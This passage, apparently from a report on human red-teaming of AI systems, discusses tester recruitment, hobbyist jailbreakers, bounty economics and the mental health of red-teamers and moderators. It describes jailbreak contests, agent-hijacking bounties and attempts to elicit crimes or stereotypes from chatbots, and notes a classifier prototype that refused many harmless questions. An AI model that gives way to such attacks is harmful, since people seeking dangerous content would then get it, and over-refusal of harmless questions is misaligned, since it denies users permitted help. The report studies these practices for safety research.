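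The online group may have included specialists too, and it covered fewer countries. Laypeople are also unusually well prepared to test for cultural bias, because growing up somewhere teaches people its stereotypes. In Aroyo and colleagues' comparison, an in-house safety expert marked as unsafe many conversations that a majority of the crowd passed, which suggests a larger difference in judgment. Neither study compared doctors or chemists with laypeople, who would have much more to learn in those fields.

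Specialists may not write like the people who will use the system. An ordinary patient may leave out the symptom that a doctor would mention first. If doctors do all the testing, they may include that symptom out of habit and never see how the model responds without it. A doctor and a patient working together could provide both realistic questions and medical judgment.

Testers told to imitate ordinary users don't always do so. One tester in Singapore listed people from Seoul, Jeolla and Gyeongsang, told the model to choose the prettiest, and added "i'm begging you". Few users would ask this. The model chose the person from Seoul, who was first on the list, and IMDA suspected that models sometimes just pick the first option in such questions.

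People who know a field also tend to test for problems that people in it already worry about. Four of Singapore's five categories came from concerns that several countries shared, and 90.5% of the accepted failures from the in-person event fell into those four. The scoring encouraged testers to cover those categories, so the figure doesn't show that other problems were rare. Real users' complaints, many of them about advice, differed from the test conversations, which suggests that testing for known concerns can miss a lot.

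### Harms that take weeks to appear

A chatbot can give an acceptable answer to every message and still leave someone worse off. A lonely person might talk to one every evening, find it easier than talking to friends, and gradually stop seeing them. There may be no single reply that a tester could flag, because the harm comes from the pattern of use. A specialist reading one evening's conversation might see only kind replies.

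Short tests rule out this kind of discovery. Singapore's first challenge limited testers to three prompts, and 86.1% of the accepted failures needed only one. *AIR-BENCH Live* also scores individual requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every request about suicide and self-harm in that benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't measure the effects of months of companionship.

An expert who pretends to be a lonely user for an afternoon can't develop the attachment that a real user might form over a month, or easily reproduce the circumstances that make someone vulnerable. A user who has become dependent on a chatbot might not report a problem either, and might give it excellent ratings because it has become so important to them. A friend or clinician who knew the person before could be better placed to notice the change.

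If one regular user in 200 became harmfully dependent on a chatbot within four weeks (an invented rate), fifty experts testing it for an afternoon would find no cases. Even if they used it normally for four weeks and were as susceptible as other users, the chance of at least one case among them would be only 22%. Among 1,000 ordinary users over the same period, the chance would be above 99%.

Finding a case would not show that the chatbot caused it. If 2% of people withdraw from their friends in a typical month, about 20 of those 1,000 users would do so even without the chatbot, and five extra cases would be hard to distinguish from chance. To detect the effect reliably, researchers would need to follow a much larger group, compare it with similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all, and have clinicians assess both groups.

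## Why do people take part, and what do pay and prizes steer them towards?

Curious people have run many short tests of AI systems in their free time, though a study that followed thousands of chatbot users for months would need a sponsor. Developers also attract testers with wages, prizes and bounties. What testers hope to gain affects which faults they spend time on.

### Testing for fun

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers first approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each to suggest others. The group included a game designer, a student, professors, someone who handled inventory at a weed farm, and a few members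 of professional red teams.

Most of them did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another described getting "trapped for an hour or two" by a question he had not planned to explore. Many also worried about what the models might do. One wanted the public to see that a company's safeguards would fail as soon as a clever opponent tested them. Other motives included attention on social media and the hope of a job. A few months later, Bloomberg's Metz (2023) reported the same playfulness in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*.

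People rarely admit to bad motives in an interview, and the researchers studied only those who shared their work openly. They also recruited through a small circle. One participant estimated that the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people.

Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees were men. Inie and her co-authors suggest that women may be less interested in tinkering with technology. But they had approached twelve people who were not men, and eight declined. If all twelve had agreed, they would have made up a third of the sample, so the hobby was probably less male than the interviews suggest.

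People who test for fun are drawn to some faults more than others. Participants described games in which they tried to get a model to suggest crimes, explain how to raise the dead or recommend eating human flesh. Anyone can see at a glance that such an attempt has worked, and the result makes a better screenshot than slightly worse career advice for women. Inie and colleagues list the specific harms that came up in the interviews, and only two people mentioned bias against particular groups. The interviewers hadn't asked about harms directly, so this is a rough guide to what was on people's minds. One participant thought it hardly mattered if an AI system made racist remarks.

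Most non-professional participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. Most kept no orderly record of their attempts. Much of what they learned survived only in screenshots scattered across the internet, where a developer might never see it.

### When unpaid testers object

Volunteers may feel differently about working for nothing when a company sets the terms. In November 2024, some of the about 300 artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested by putting a tool online that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they said that OpenAI had invited them as testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but was using them for free labour and publicity. They pointed out that investors valued the company at $150 billion. They also objected to needing its approval before sharing their videos.

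OpenAI suspended access within hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool.

Both descriptions can be true. Like hobbyists, these artists could stop if they got bored or annoyed. But if the people who resent the terms leave, those who remain will tend to like the company or hope for something from it. An organiser would then hear less from artists who think a video generator threatens their living, and those artists might be the quickest to notice that it had copied somebody's style. The protest doesn't show whether this happened with Sora.

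### What each kind of pay rewards

Pay can bring in people who could not afford to volunteer, and each way of paying rewards some kinds of work more than others.

| Payment | What it rewards | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Time spent, whatever the result | Little, unless the employer sets targets |
| By the task | Finishing quickly | Following up an odd answer |
| Prizes | Scoring well under the contest's rules | Faults that earn few points |
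| By accepted fault | Faults that are quick to find and easy to prove | Slow, subtle or already reported faults |
| None | Whatever the tester enjoys or cares about | Dull or unpleasant work |

Google DeepMind's STAR study paid testers by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush, but they also earned nothing extra for finding a fault. Hourly pay therefore relies on testers being conscientious or on somebody checking their work. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers by the task, which helps explain why some reused a template. The points system at DEF CON may have discouraged contestants from attempting slow tasks.

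When testers are paid for each accepted fault, their incentives depend heavily on the detailed rules. Under Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026, which cover its software and infrastructure, only the first report of a flaw can earn a reward, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single reward. These rules stop people from collecting twice for the same discovery, but they also encourage testers to report a problem before they have explored how far it extends.

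Paying only the first finder can also inflate an organiser's estimate of how many faults remain unfound. In the earlier example of Chao's formula, 20 faults found once and 10 found twice gave an estimate of 20 still unseen. If the second finder doesn't report in five of those ten cases, the counts become 25 and 5, and the estimate rises to 62.5.

Rules about proof exclude other faults. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers attacks in which hostile text takes control of a person's AI agent, a system that can act on their behalf. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet a criminal who tried it on 20 people would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also gives hunters little reason to study rare failures.

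### A bounty hunter chooses a target

A hunter who wants to earn money has to consider more than the advertised reward. The expected payment, meaning the average over many similar attempts, is

P(find) × P(first) × P(accept) × reward

P(first) is the chance that nobody else has already reported the fault, and P(accept) is the chance that the company then agrees to pay. Imagine a hunter choosing between an attack on an AI agent and a pattern of biased career advice. All the numbers are invented, and both faults carry the same reward:

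| | Attack on an agent | Biased career advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 10 | 60 |
| Chance of finding it | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of being first | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of acceptance | 90% | 20% |
| Reward | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected payment | $630 | $475 |
| Expected payment per hour | $63 | About $8 |

The attack on the agent pays about eight times as much per hour as the bias, even though the hunter is more than twice as likely to find the bias and hardly anyone else is looking for it. One biased answer proves little, so the hunter has to collect hundreds of answers about otherwise identical men and women, and the company may still dispute what they show. The reward for bias would have to rise to nearly $40,000 to match the attack's hourly pay. Clearer rules would help too, but the hunter would still earn only about $32 an hour from bias if the company accepted 80% of such reports,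 and would earn nothing from it if the company excluded bias altogether.

Averages also leave out the risk. The attack on the agent has only a 12.6% chance of earning anything. After ten such attempts, or 100 hours of work, the hunter has a 26% chance of having earned nothing. People with a salary or savings can afford that risk, but someone who needs to pay rent may do better with an hourly job. Bounties therefore probably select for people with other income as well as for skill.

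Bounty money can be spread unevenly, as it was at curl, a free data-transfer program that many other programs rely on. In the first five and a half years of curl's bounty, hunters filed 477 reports and earned $84,260, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. That is about $177 per report, although a successful one earned $1,220 on average. Twenty-seven people received money, and the top five took 69% of it.

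### Does more money bring more faults?

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used HackerOne data to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to the size of the reward. They put the elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme, so a 10% increase in rewards brings only 1 to 2% more valid reports. If that holds for larger changes, doubling rewards would bring 7 to 15% more. They concluded that much of what motivates hackers isn't money.

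The estimate counts reports but doesn't measure how hard the faults were to find. A higher reward might persuade one expert to spend a month on a difficult flaw, adding only one report to the total. The estimate also describes what happens when a whole programme pays more, whereas the hunter in the example was choosing between two faults. Even people who would hunt for little money may prefer the better-paid target.

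Hunters' own accounts suggest that scope, the list of what a programme will pay for, strongly influences that choice. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 hunters rate those factors and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, and scope mattered most in choosing between programmes. Reputation came near the bottom. The worst problems were with communication, such as companies that didn't reply or disputed what a hunter had found.

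The bounty hunters and the early jailbreakers wanted different things, so the hunters' low rating for reputation doesn't necessarily conflict with what the jailbreakers said about attention on social media. Points on a bounty platform are also a different kind of recognition from having 100,000 people see your joke. Hunters who had already given up on bounties were less likely to answer the survey, so it may understate the problems with communication.

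Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI's typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average in November 2026. Based on Sridhar and Ng's estimate, a fourfold rise would bring 15 to 32% more valid reports. OpenAI also introduced bonuses for clear, well-supported reports and for returning hackers. The loyalty bonus goes against Maillart and colleagues' advice to concentrate on newcomers, though separate bonuses for testing new features may offset this by giving experienced hackers something new to examine.

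### Why curl stopped paying

Rewards also attract people who have found nothing. In the early years of curl's bug bounty, about 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, and the team could dismiss most of the bad ones within minutes. Then AI models made it easy to write a long, convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) says that the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025.

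Three or four members of the security team usually spent between half an hour and three hours on each report. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the team spends 20 hours for every real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5% are. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

If a bug bounty hunter can use an AI model to produce a report in five minutes, and one report in a hundred earns $500, the hunter makes $60 an hour on average. The other 99 reports take the hunter little effort, but curl's volunteers still have to read them.

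The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. Over seven years, it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and bug hunters had earned more than $100,000. The project said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that bounties give people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Stenberg decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because it would put off some people who had found real flaws.

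In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the junk had stopped but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The economics alone would not have predicted this increase. The share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI help. In one week that October, curl received about ten reports a day (Stenberg's weekly note, 24 October). Stenberg now described AI-assisted reports as "typically accurate and correct" (*ignore the slop*, 2026). The volume still threatened to overwhelm the team, so curl moved reports of minor flaws into the open, where anyone can help assess them (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

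It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. AI models got better during the same months, and the project twice changed how it received reports. Other free software projects that Stenberg asked had also seen more and better reports. Money can't fully explain the original surge in reports either, because similar projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, did not see a comparable rise.

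On 1 October 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the vast majority" of the automated reports were invalid. Google was paying between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, while curl was paying nothing and getting mostly accurate reports. The two programmes differ in many ways, but the comparison supports Stenberg's view that money attracts junk reports.

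The same problem could be worse for reports of faults in an AI model's behaviour. A programmer can often run the code to see whether a reported vulnerability exists, but to check a claim that a chatbot gives worse advice to one group, a reviewer has to repeat the test many times and decide what counts as worse. Reviewers could miss an important report among a few hundred plausible but worthless ones.

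### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI started paying for security flaws in April 2023, and bug hunters found 14 within a day, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). It did not pay for faults in its models' output because, it said, these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

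Both OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some faults in how their models behave, but usually only for serious ones that hunters can demonstrate on demand:

| Programme | Who can enter | Top reward | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | The public | $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in its software |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | The public | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways around account controls |
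| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks |
| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | The public | Not in its rules | Flaws in its code and infrastructure |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty, May 2025 | Invited researchers | $25,000 | Universal jailbreaks on weapons of mass destruction |

A universal jailbreak works across many questions on a subject, so it is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that extracts one answer. Rewards for finding one have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 a year later (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). OpenAI raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it made its biology bounty a permanent programme (OpenAI, 2026).

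The $7,500 figure for the safety bounty comes from Quinn, a journalist who covered its launch. On those numbers, the top reward for a security report is 23 times the top reward for a report to the public safety programme. The gap may partly reflect the market, since criminals will pay for a way into a company's systems but have little use for evidence that a chatbot stereotypes Malays.

Someone who found the "ceca" insult would probably earn nothing from any of these programmes. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language. OpenAI may consider other faults if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy, but one regional slur would be unlikely to qualify. Anthropic's public rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements, and the company asks people to report these to a separate email address, without promising payment. Both companies would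 also reject a report that a model gives slightly worse medical advice in Swahili, unless OpenAI made an exception.

Some programmes give the full prize to only one winner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get one jailbreak through all five test questions, with smaller awards at the company's discretion. If 100 equally skilled people entered and one of them was certain to win, each would earn an average of $250 from the main prize. At 40 hours each, that is just over $6 an hour. People who enter a contest like that probably enjoy the challenge, want the winner's reputation or think they are much better than the other entrants.

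### What invited and public contests have found

Anthropic has published results from both an invited and a public test of the filters it built to stop jailbreaks about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited test, a bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week. 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels of the challenge. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

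The public did better than the invited researchers, but may have faced an easier target. The prototype the researchers tested refused so many harmless questions that it was impractical to use, and Anthropic loosened the filters before the public test. Both contests also drew on people who wanted to break a filter, and neither set out to find other kinds of harm.

The prize money came to about $15 for each hour the public spent testing, including the hours of the 335 people who did not pass every level. Few companies could hire skilled testers at that rate. A contest is cheap for the organiser because most entrants are unpaid, but this also makes it hard to ask them to test anything dull.

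Gray Swan's 2025 contest was even larger. It offered about $170,000 in prizes, or roughly nine cents per attempt. The successful attacks gave developers many examples to learn from, but contestants could reuse a method that worked, so the number of distinct weaknesses was certainly smaller than the number of successes.

### Has anyone paid for reports of bias?

In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for evidence of bias in the software that chose which part of a photograph to show in its feed. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and found that the software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions. Another entrant found that it favoured English text over Arabic when an image contained both.

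The contest weakens the argument that social harms don't suit a bounty. Kulynych's method was repeatable, and another person could check the result without sharing his sense of what is offensive. The Arabic finding shows how an open contest can bring in knowledge that a company's own team may lack. But the first prize was only $3,500, and Twitter had already begun to drop automatic cropping before the contest, so the company risked little by inviting criticism. The contest never became a regular programme, and Twitter dismissed most of the team responsible for it after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

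Other organisations have since run bias bounties. The US Defense Department ran one for chatbots in early 2024, and Humane Intelligence, which helped to organise the DEF CON contest, has run several. These are separate events with fixed budgets, so a person who notices a biased answer at another time may have no open bounty to report it to, although there is one for security flaws in ChatGPT.

### The case for narrow bounties

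A developer with $50,000 to spend on rewards for jailbreaks has good reason to offer it for those that get a model to help with biological weapons. One working method could help somebody kill thousands of people, while a rude answer usually does limited harm. Finding a universal jailbreak may also take weeks of skilled work, which hardly anyone would do for a small reward. If the developer split the money into a thousand payments of $50, it would mostly get reports of faults that were easy to find.

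Narrow rules also keep the reviewers' workload manageable. Anthropic limited its jailbreak bounty to invited researchers so that it could respond quickly to their reports. A bounty for any offensive answer would attract many more reports than staff could read, and curl's experience suggests that some hunters would use AI to generate hundreds of them. With a fixed set of biology questions, hunters and reviewers both know what counts as success.

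This is a good argument for narrow bounties, provided that the developer looks for other harms in another way. Hourly pay makes more sense for slow or disputed faults, because the tester earns the same rate however long the search takes and whether or not anyone else agrees with the result. Developers can also set the subject in advance, as Google DeepMind did when it assigned testers a group to target. A biology bounty, however large, cannot make up for a missing test of medical advice in Swahili, and the developer would learn nothing about that advice from a year without a winner.

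## What does the work do to the people who do it?

Some of the faults that bounties leave out are also unpleasant to look for. To check whether a chatbot will describe the abuse of a child, a tester has to ask for the description and read it. Very few researchers have measured what this does to testers, so most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who see similar material. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies of moderators and little agreement on what such studies should measure. Companies have nevertheless paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder.

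People with PTSD have flashbacks and other unwanted memories of a traumatic event, and they often avoid reminders of it. Since 2013, the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use has listed repeatedly seeing details of other people's traumas on a screen as a possible cause, but only if the person sees them as part of a job.

### What happened when clinicians interviewed moderators

The most thorough study of moderators so far is *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), conducted at the University of Washington with funding from Microsoft. The researchers first surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and each had about 13 unwanted memories of it in the previous two weeks.

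The researchers then studied 45 people near Seattle. Nineteen were moderators, and the other 26 labelled data or provided technical support, jobs in which they didn't expect to see anything disturbing. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. Everyone filled in questionnaires and had a diagnostic interview with a supervised trainee clinical psychologist.

| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
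|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 1 person | Nobody |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | No interviews | 3 people | Nobody |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | No interviews | 11 people | 7 people |

On the questionnaires, five of the 19 US moderators (26%) appeared to have PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Such questionnaires help identify people a clinician should examine, but they can greatly overstate how many are ill. The 26% is therefore hard to compare with the general-population rates of up to 8.4% that Gauthier and colleagues cite alongside it. The US moderators' questionnaire results did not differ from the comparison workers' by more than chance could explain.

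The interviewers did find a difference in the severity of PTSD symptoms. The moderators averaged 5.6 points on a scale from 0 to 80, and the comparison workers averaged 0.04, both far below the level of illness. The paper reports the difference as *d* = 1.50. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect, but *d* can be large when the gap is small, as it is here, if the scores within each group are close together.

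One comparison worker scored 1 and all the others scored 0. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a trauma that met the manual's definition. They recorded such a trauma for every moderator, but for only one comparison worker. Many of the zeros may therefore reflect this rule more than the workers' health.

The results for depression are also less clear than they first look. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the comparison workers. The paper describes this as moderators being eight times as likely to have one, but the groups no longer differed three months later. More moderators had been depressed at some point in their lives, but some may have been depressed before they took the job. The comparison workers were more likely to drink at hazardous levels. Nobody assessed either group before they started work, so the study can't show that moderation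 caused any of these problems.

It gives better clues about which moderators struggle. People who were under more stress generally, or who coped by avoiding their problems, tended to have more symptoms, and those who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing tended to be more depressed. The strongest predictor was how often people had thoughts such as "I'm a loser", but such thoughts are close to being a symptom of depression themselves, which makes the finding less informative. The number of hours a day people spent on distressing material did not predict their symptoms, but most spent only two to four, which left little variation to study.

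### Why surveys of moderators disagree

Three other surveys used the same questionnaire, the CORE-10, which has ten questions about distress over the past week. For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Of the 188 who completed the questionnaire, 53.0% scored above the cutoff for people who may need clinical help, 34.6% had moderate-to-severe distress, and only 6.9% scored in the healthy range.

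Later papers have mixed up these figures. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives 93.1% as the share of moderators with moderate-to-severe distress, but that is the share outside the healthy range. About a third had moderate-to-severe distress.

An anonymous online survey may attract people whom the job has hurt. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying a single company in the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators answered. Of these, 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress and another 24.4% were in the healthy range. The lower level of distress could mean that the first survey attracted too many unhappy people, or that this company was a better place to work. More than half of its moderators had moved from customer support, and half of those said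 their wellbeing had improved since the move, which suggests that customer support can be worse for wellbeing than moderating for a decent employer.

The results from Africa are much worse. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 countries, most of whom had worked for contractors serving Meta or TikTok. The moderators' average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco found, and 55% scored 20 or more. The true gap is wider than the difference between that 55% and Spence and DeMarco's 24.4%, because their three categories account for everyone, so the 24.4% must include people who scored below 20.

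Some of that gap could come from recruitment. Abdelkadir and colleagues found people through moderators' online groups, where those with grievances may be more active. They also included no current Meta moderators, because they worried that taking part would expose those workers to scrutiny. But their interviews describe hardships that would distress people in almost any job. Employers advertised the work as translation or customer service, then let migrants' work permits expire, which left some afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. Non-disclosure agreements stopped workers from talking about any of it.

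Distress also seems to have causes other than the disturbing content itself. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the highest of seven levels of exposure to that content scored about 5.4 points higher on distress than people with the lowest. Former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not. This doesn't show that a new job reduces distress, since people who feel better may also find work more easily. But a company that improved its filters and ignored pay, permits and job security could leave much of the distress unaddressed.

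Former TikTok moderators were also more distressed than current ones, with average scores of 21.1 and 17.2. The harm may last after people leave, or the most distressed may be the most likely to leave. Only a study that follows the same people from their first day could distinguish between these explanations.

### The people who read for AI companies

Moderators in Kenya have also worked on AI systems. OpenAI sent written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to Sama, an outsourcing company that had been moderating for Facebook. Kenyan workers there labelled the descriptions to help make ChatGPT safer, a job close to that of raters.

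No survey has separately measured the mental health of the workers on the OpenAI project. The closest figures are for Facebook moderators in the same country. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a December 2024 Guardian report that more than 140 of these moderators had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. This count doesn't show what share of the workforce was ill. The Facebook moderators also watched videos of real killings, while the workers on the OpenAI project read text. Text may be easier to bear, but neither group's results show whether it is.

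Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that reads ChatGPT users' messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One member, Sarah, used to feel that "she read people's diaries for a living". Someone who reads a desperate message too late doesn't have the comfort of having dealt with the problem, as a moderator who removes a video does. However, nobody has yet published clinical data on the people who do this work.

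### When testers have to provoke the harm

Unlike a moderator or a rater, a red-teamer has to think up a harm, play the part of somebody who wants it, and keep trying until the system produces it. A tester checking whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, may spend an afternoon writing as a white supremacist would, using the right slang and flattering the model when it agrees. The tester then records what worked and starts again.

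Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can lead to moral injury, meaning lasting guilt or shame from doing or witnessing what one believes to be wrong. They reason that people who take an active part in causing harm often suffer more than people who only see it, and that the mind can react to a simulated act somewhat as it would to a real one. They conclude that red-teamers, who simulate harmful acts over and over, may come to think worse of themselves even though they know the victim doesn't exist.

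The evidence for the first step comes mostly from soldiers. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of anxiety, depression and intrusive thoughts. For the second step, Pendse and colleagues turn to actors, some of whom had nightmares about their characters' traumas or began to confuse a character's thoughts with their own. Actors who played patients for medical students sometimes developed the symptoms they portrayed.

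A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is closer to red-teaming. Participants gave what looked like electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when they could communicate with her only through text.

These comparisons make moral injury plausible but don't show how common it is. A racing pulse during an experiment is very different from guilt that lasts for months. A soldier who kills has ended a life, but a tester who gets a chatbot to praise a massacre has hurt nobody and may have helped to prevent harm. The tester usually also has permission, a good reason for doing it and some freedom to choose the next prompt. That freedom may matter, because other research links depression to jobs that combine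 heavy demands with little control.

Pendse and colleagues cite another team's interviews, in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had tested AI systems, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that the work takes "a deep emotional toll". These accounts show that some testers suffer, but not how common this is, because people with a bad experience have more reason to describe it. If skill does increase the strain, a few people would bear much of it, since a small minority of testers often makes most of the attacks.

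The rule about PTSD and work-related screens refers to the details of traumatic events, but the torture a chatbot describes may never have happened. A tester could therefore have the same nightmares as a moderator and still find it harder to get a diagnosis, and perhaps compensation.

### Twenty Korean testers attack a stereotype about themselves

The best measurements of how the work affects testers come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, in which Sieun Kim and colleagues worked with 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many South Koreans look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, a disparaging word for a regional college. Graduates can face discrimination when they look for a job or a spouse.

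The researchers turned away seven of the 117 volunteers who showed signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and selected people who had felt hurt by the stereotype. Each participant learned the basics of red-teaming, then spent 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot to express prejudice against *jibangdae* graduates. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

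Participants answered the same questionnaires just before and just after the task:

| What the questionnaires measured | Change after the task | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | |

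Here, *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so it can't be compared directly with the figure for the Seattle moderators. If the changes followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 would mean that about 17 of the 20 people felt more distressed afterwards. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers ran about ten such tests, so one such result could easily be a fluke.

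The interviews help explain the numbers. Several participants took the chatbot's insults as society's opinion. "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said, because the model had learned from what people write. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future.

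Testers had complicated reactions to both success and failure. One woman felt hurt by the replies but proud that her attack had worked. Another was relieved when the chatbot refused to insult her, and agreed with the reasons it gave. A man whose attacks all failed may have had the worst experience, because he had repeatedly drawn on his own humiliations to try to persuade the chatbot that he was inferior.

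Yet most participants spoke well of the experience and would do it again. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. They had rarely been able to talk openly about the prejudice, and they liked turning it into a kind of expertise. Some said they now trusted chatbots less and wanted to warn others, especially children. Kim and colleagues describe this as empowerment.

The evidence for distress is stronger than the evidence for empowerment. No questionnaire measured empowerment directly, and scores on the two most likely to detect it, which covered self-esteem and positive emotions, barely changed. The introduction to the session had also presented red-teaming as a way to make AI safer, so participants may have repeated some of what they had just heard. But a questionnaire about general self-esteem could miss a new confidence in dealing with chatbots.

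The study had no control group, so the cause of the distress is uncertain. Forty-five minutes of any difficult task might put people in a worse mood, and participants rated this one as taking a great deal of effort. Researchers could ask similar people to elicit a stereotype about somebody else, which would show how much it matters that the insults are about the tester. They could also ask people to read the same insults without provoking them, to test Pendse and colleagues' claim that taking part is worse than watching.

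The study also had no follow-up. Participants filled in the second set of questionnaires straight after the task, before a break for meditation and a long conversation with the researchers, so the distress may have faded by evening. No one reported lasting distress to the team. But a professional tester might do several such sessions a day, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up or wear off with repetition.

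The results contrast sharply with the good spirits of Anthropic's reviewers in 2022, but those reviewers could skip conversations and were reading other people's attacks, which were seldom about the reviewers themselves. The hobbyists who attacked chatbots for fun had even more freedom. Neither group's experience shows that red-teaming is harmless, and the Korean study doesn't show that it usually does harm.

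The Korean testers' distress matters for recruitment. Google DeepMind's STAR experiment had already suggested that members of a targeted group add more by judging answers than by writing attacks, and the strain of trying to elicit stereotypes about oneself is another reason to have outsiders write most of the attacks. Relying on outsiders would lose some attacks that only members would think of, such as one participant's imitation of wealthy parents discussing a tutor from a regional university.

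### Which protections work?

Employers have tried many ways to protect moderators, but researchers have tested few of them properly. Most of the evidence shows only that people with a certain kind of support feel better or worse than people without it.

**Support from colleagues** has shown some of the most encouraging results. In the 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators who talked to colleagues about upsetting material were less distressed, as were those who heard how their work had helped users. Once the researchers accounted for these factors and for guilt about taking breaks, the link between frequent exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. But distress may make people withdraw from their colleagues or feel guilty about resting, in which case the support would look more protective than it is.

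Peer support is inexpensive and may suit testers well, provided they are allowed to talk. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers from different companies could meet to discuss how the work makes them feel without revealing what they found. They also recommend telling testers which safety features resulted from their work. A freelance tester who submits a report and never hears back gets neither kind of support.

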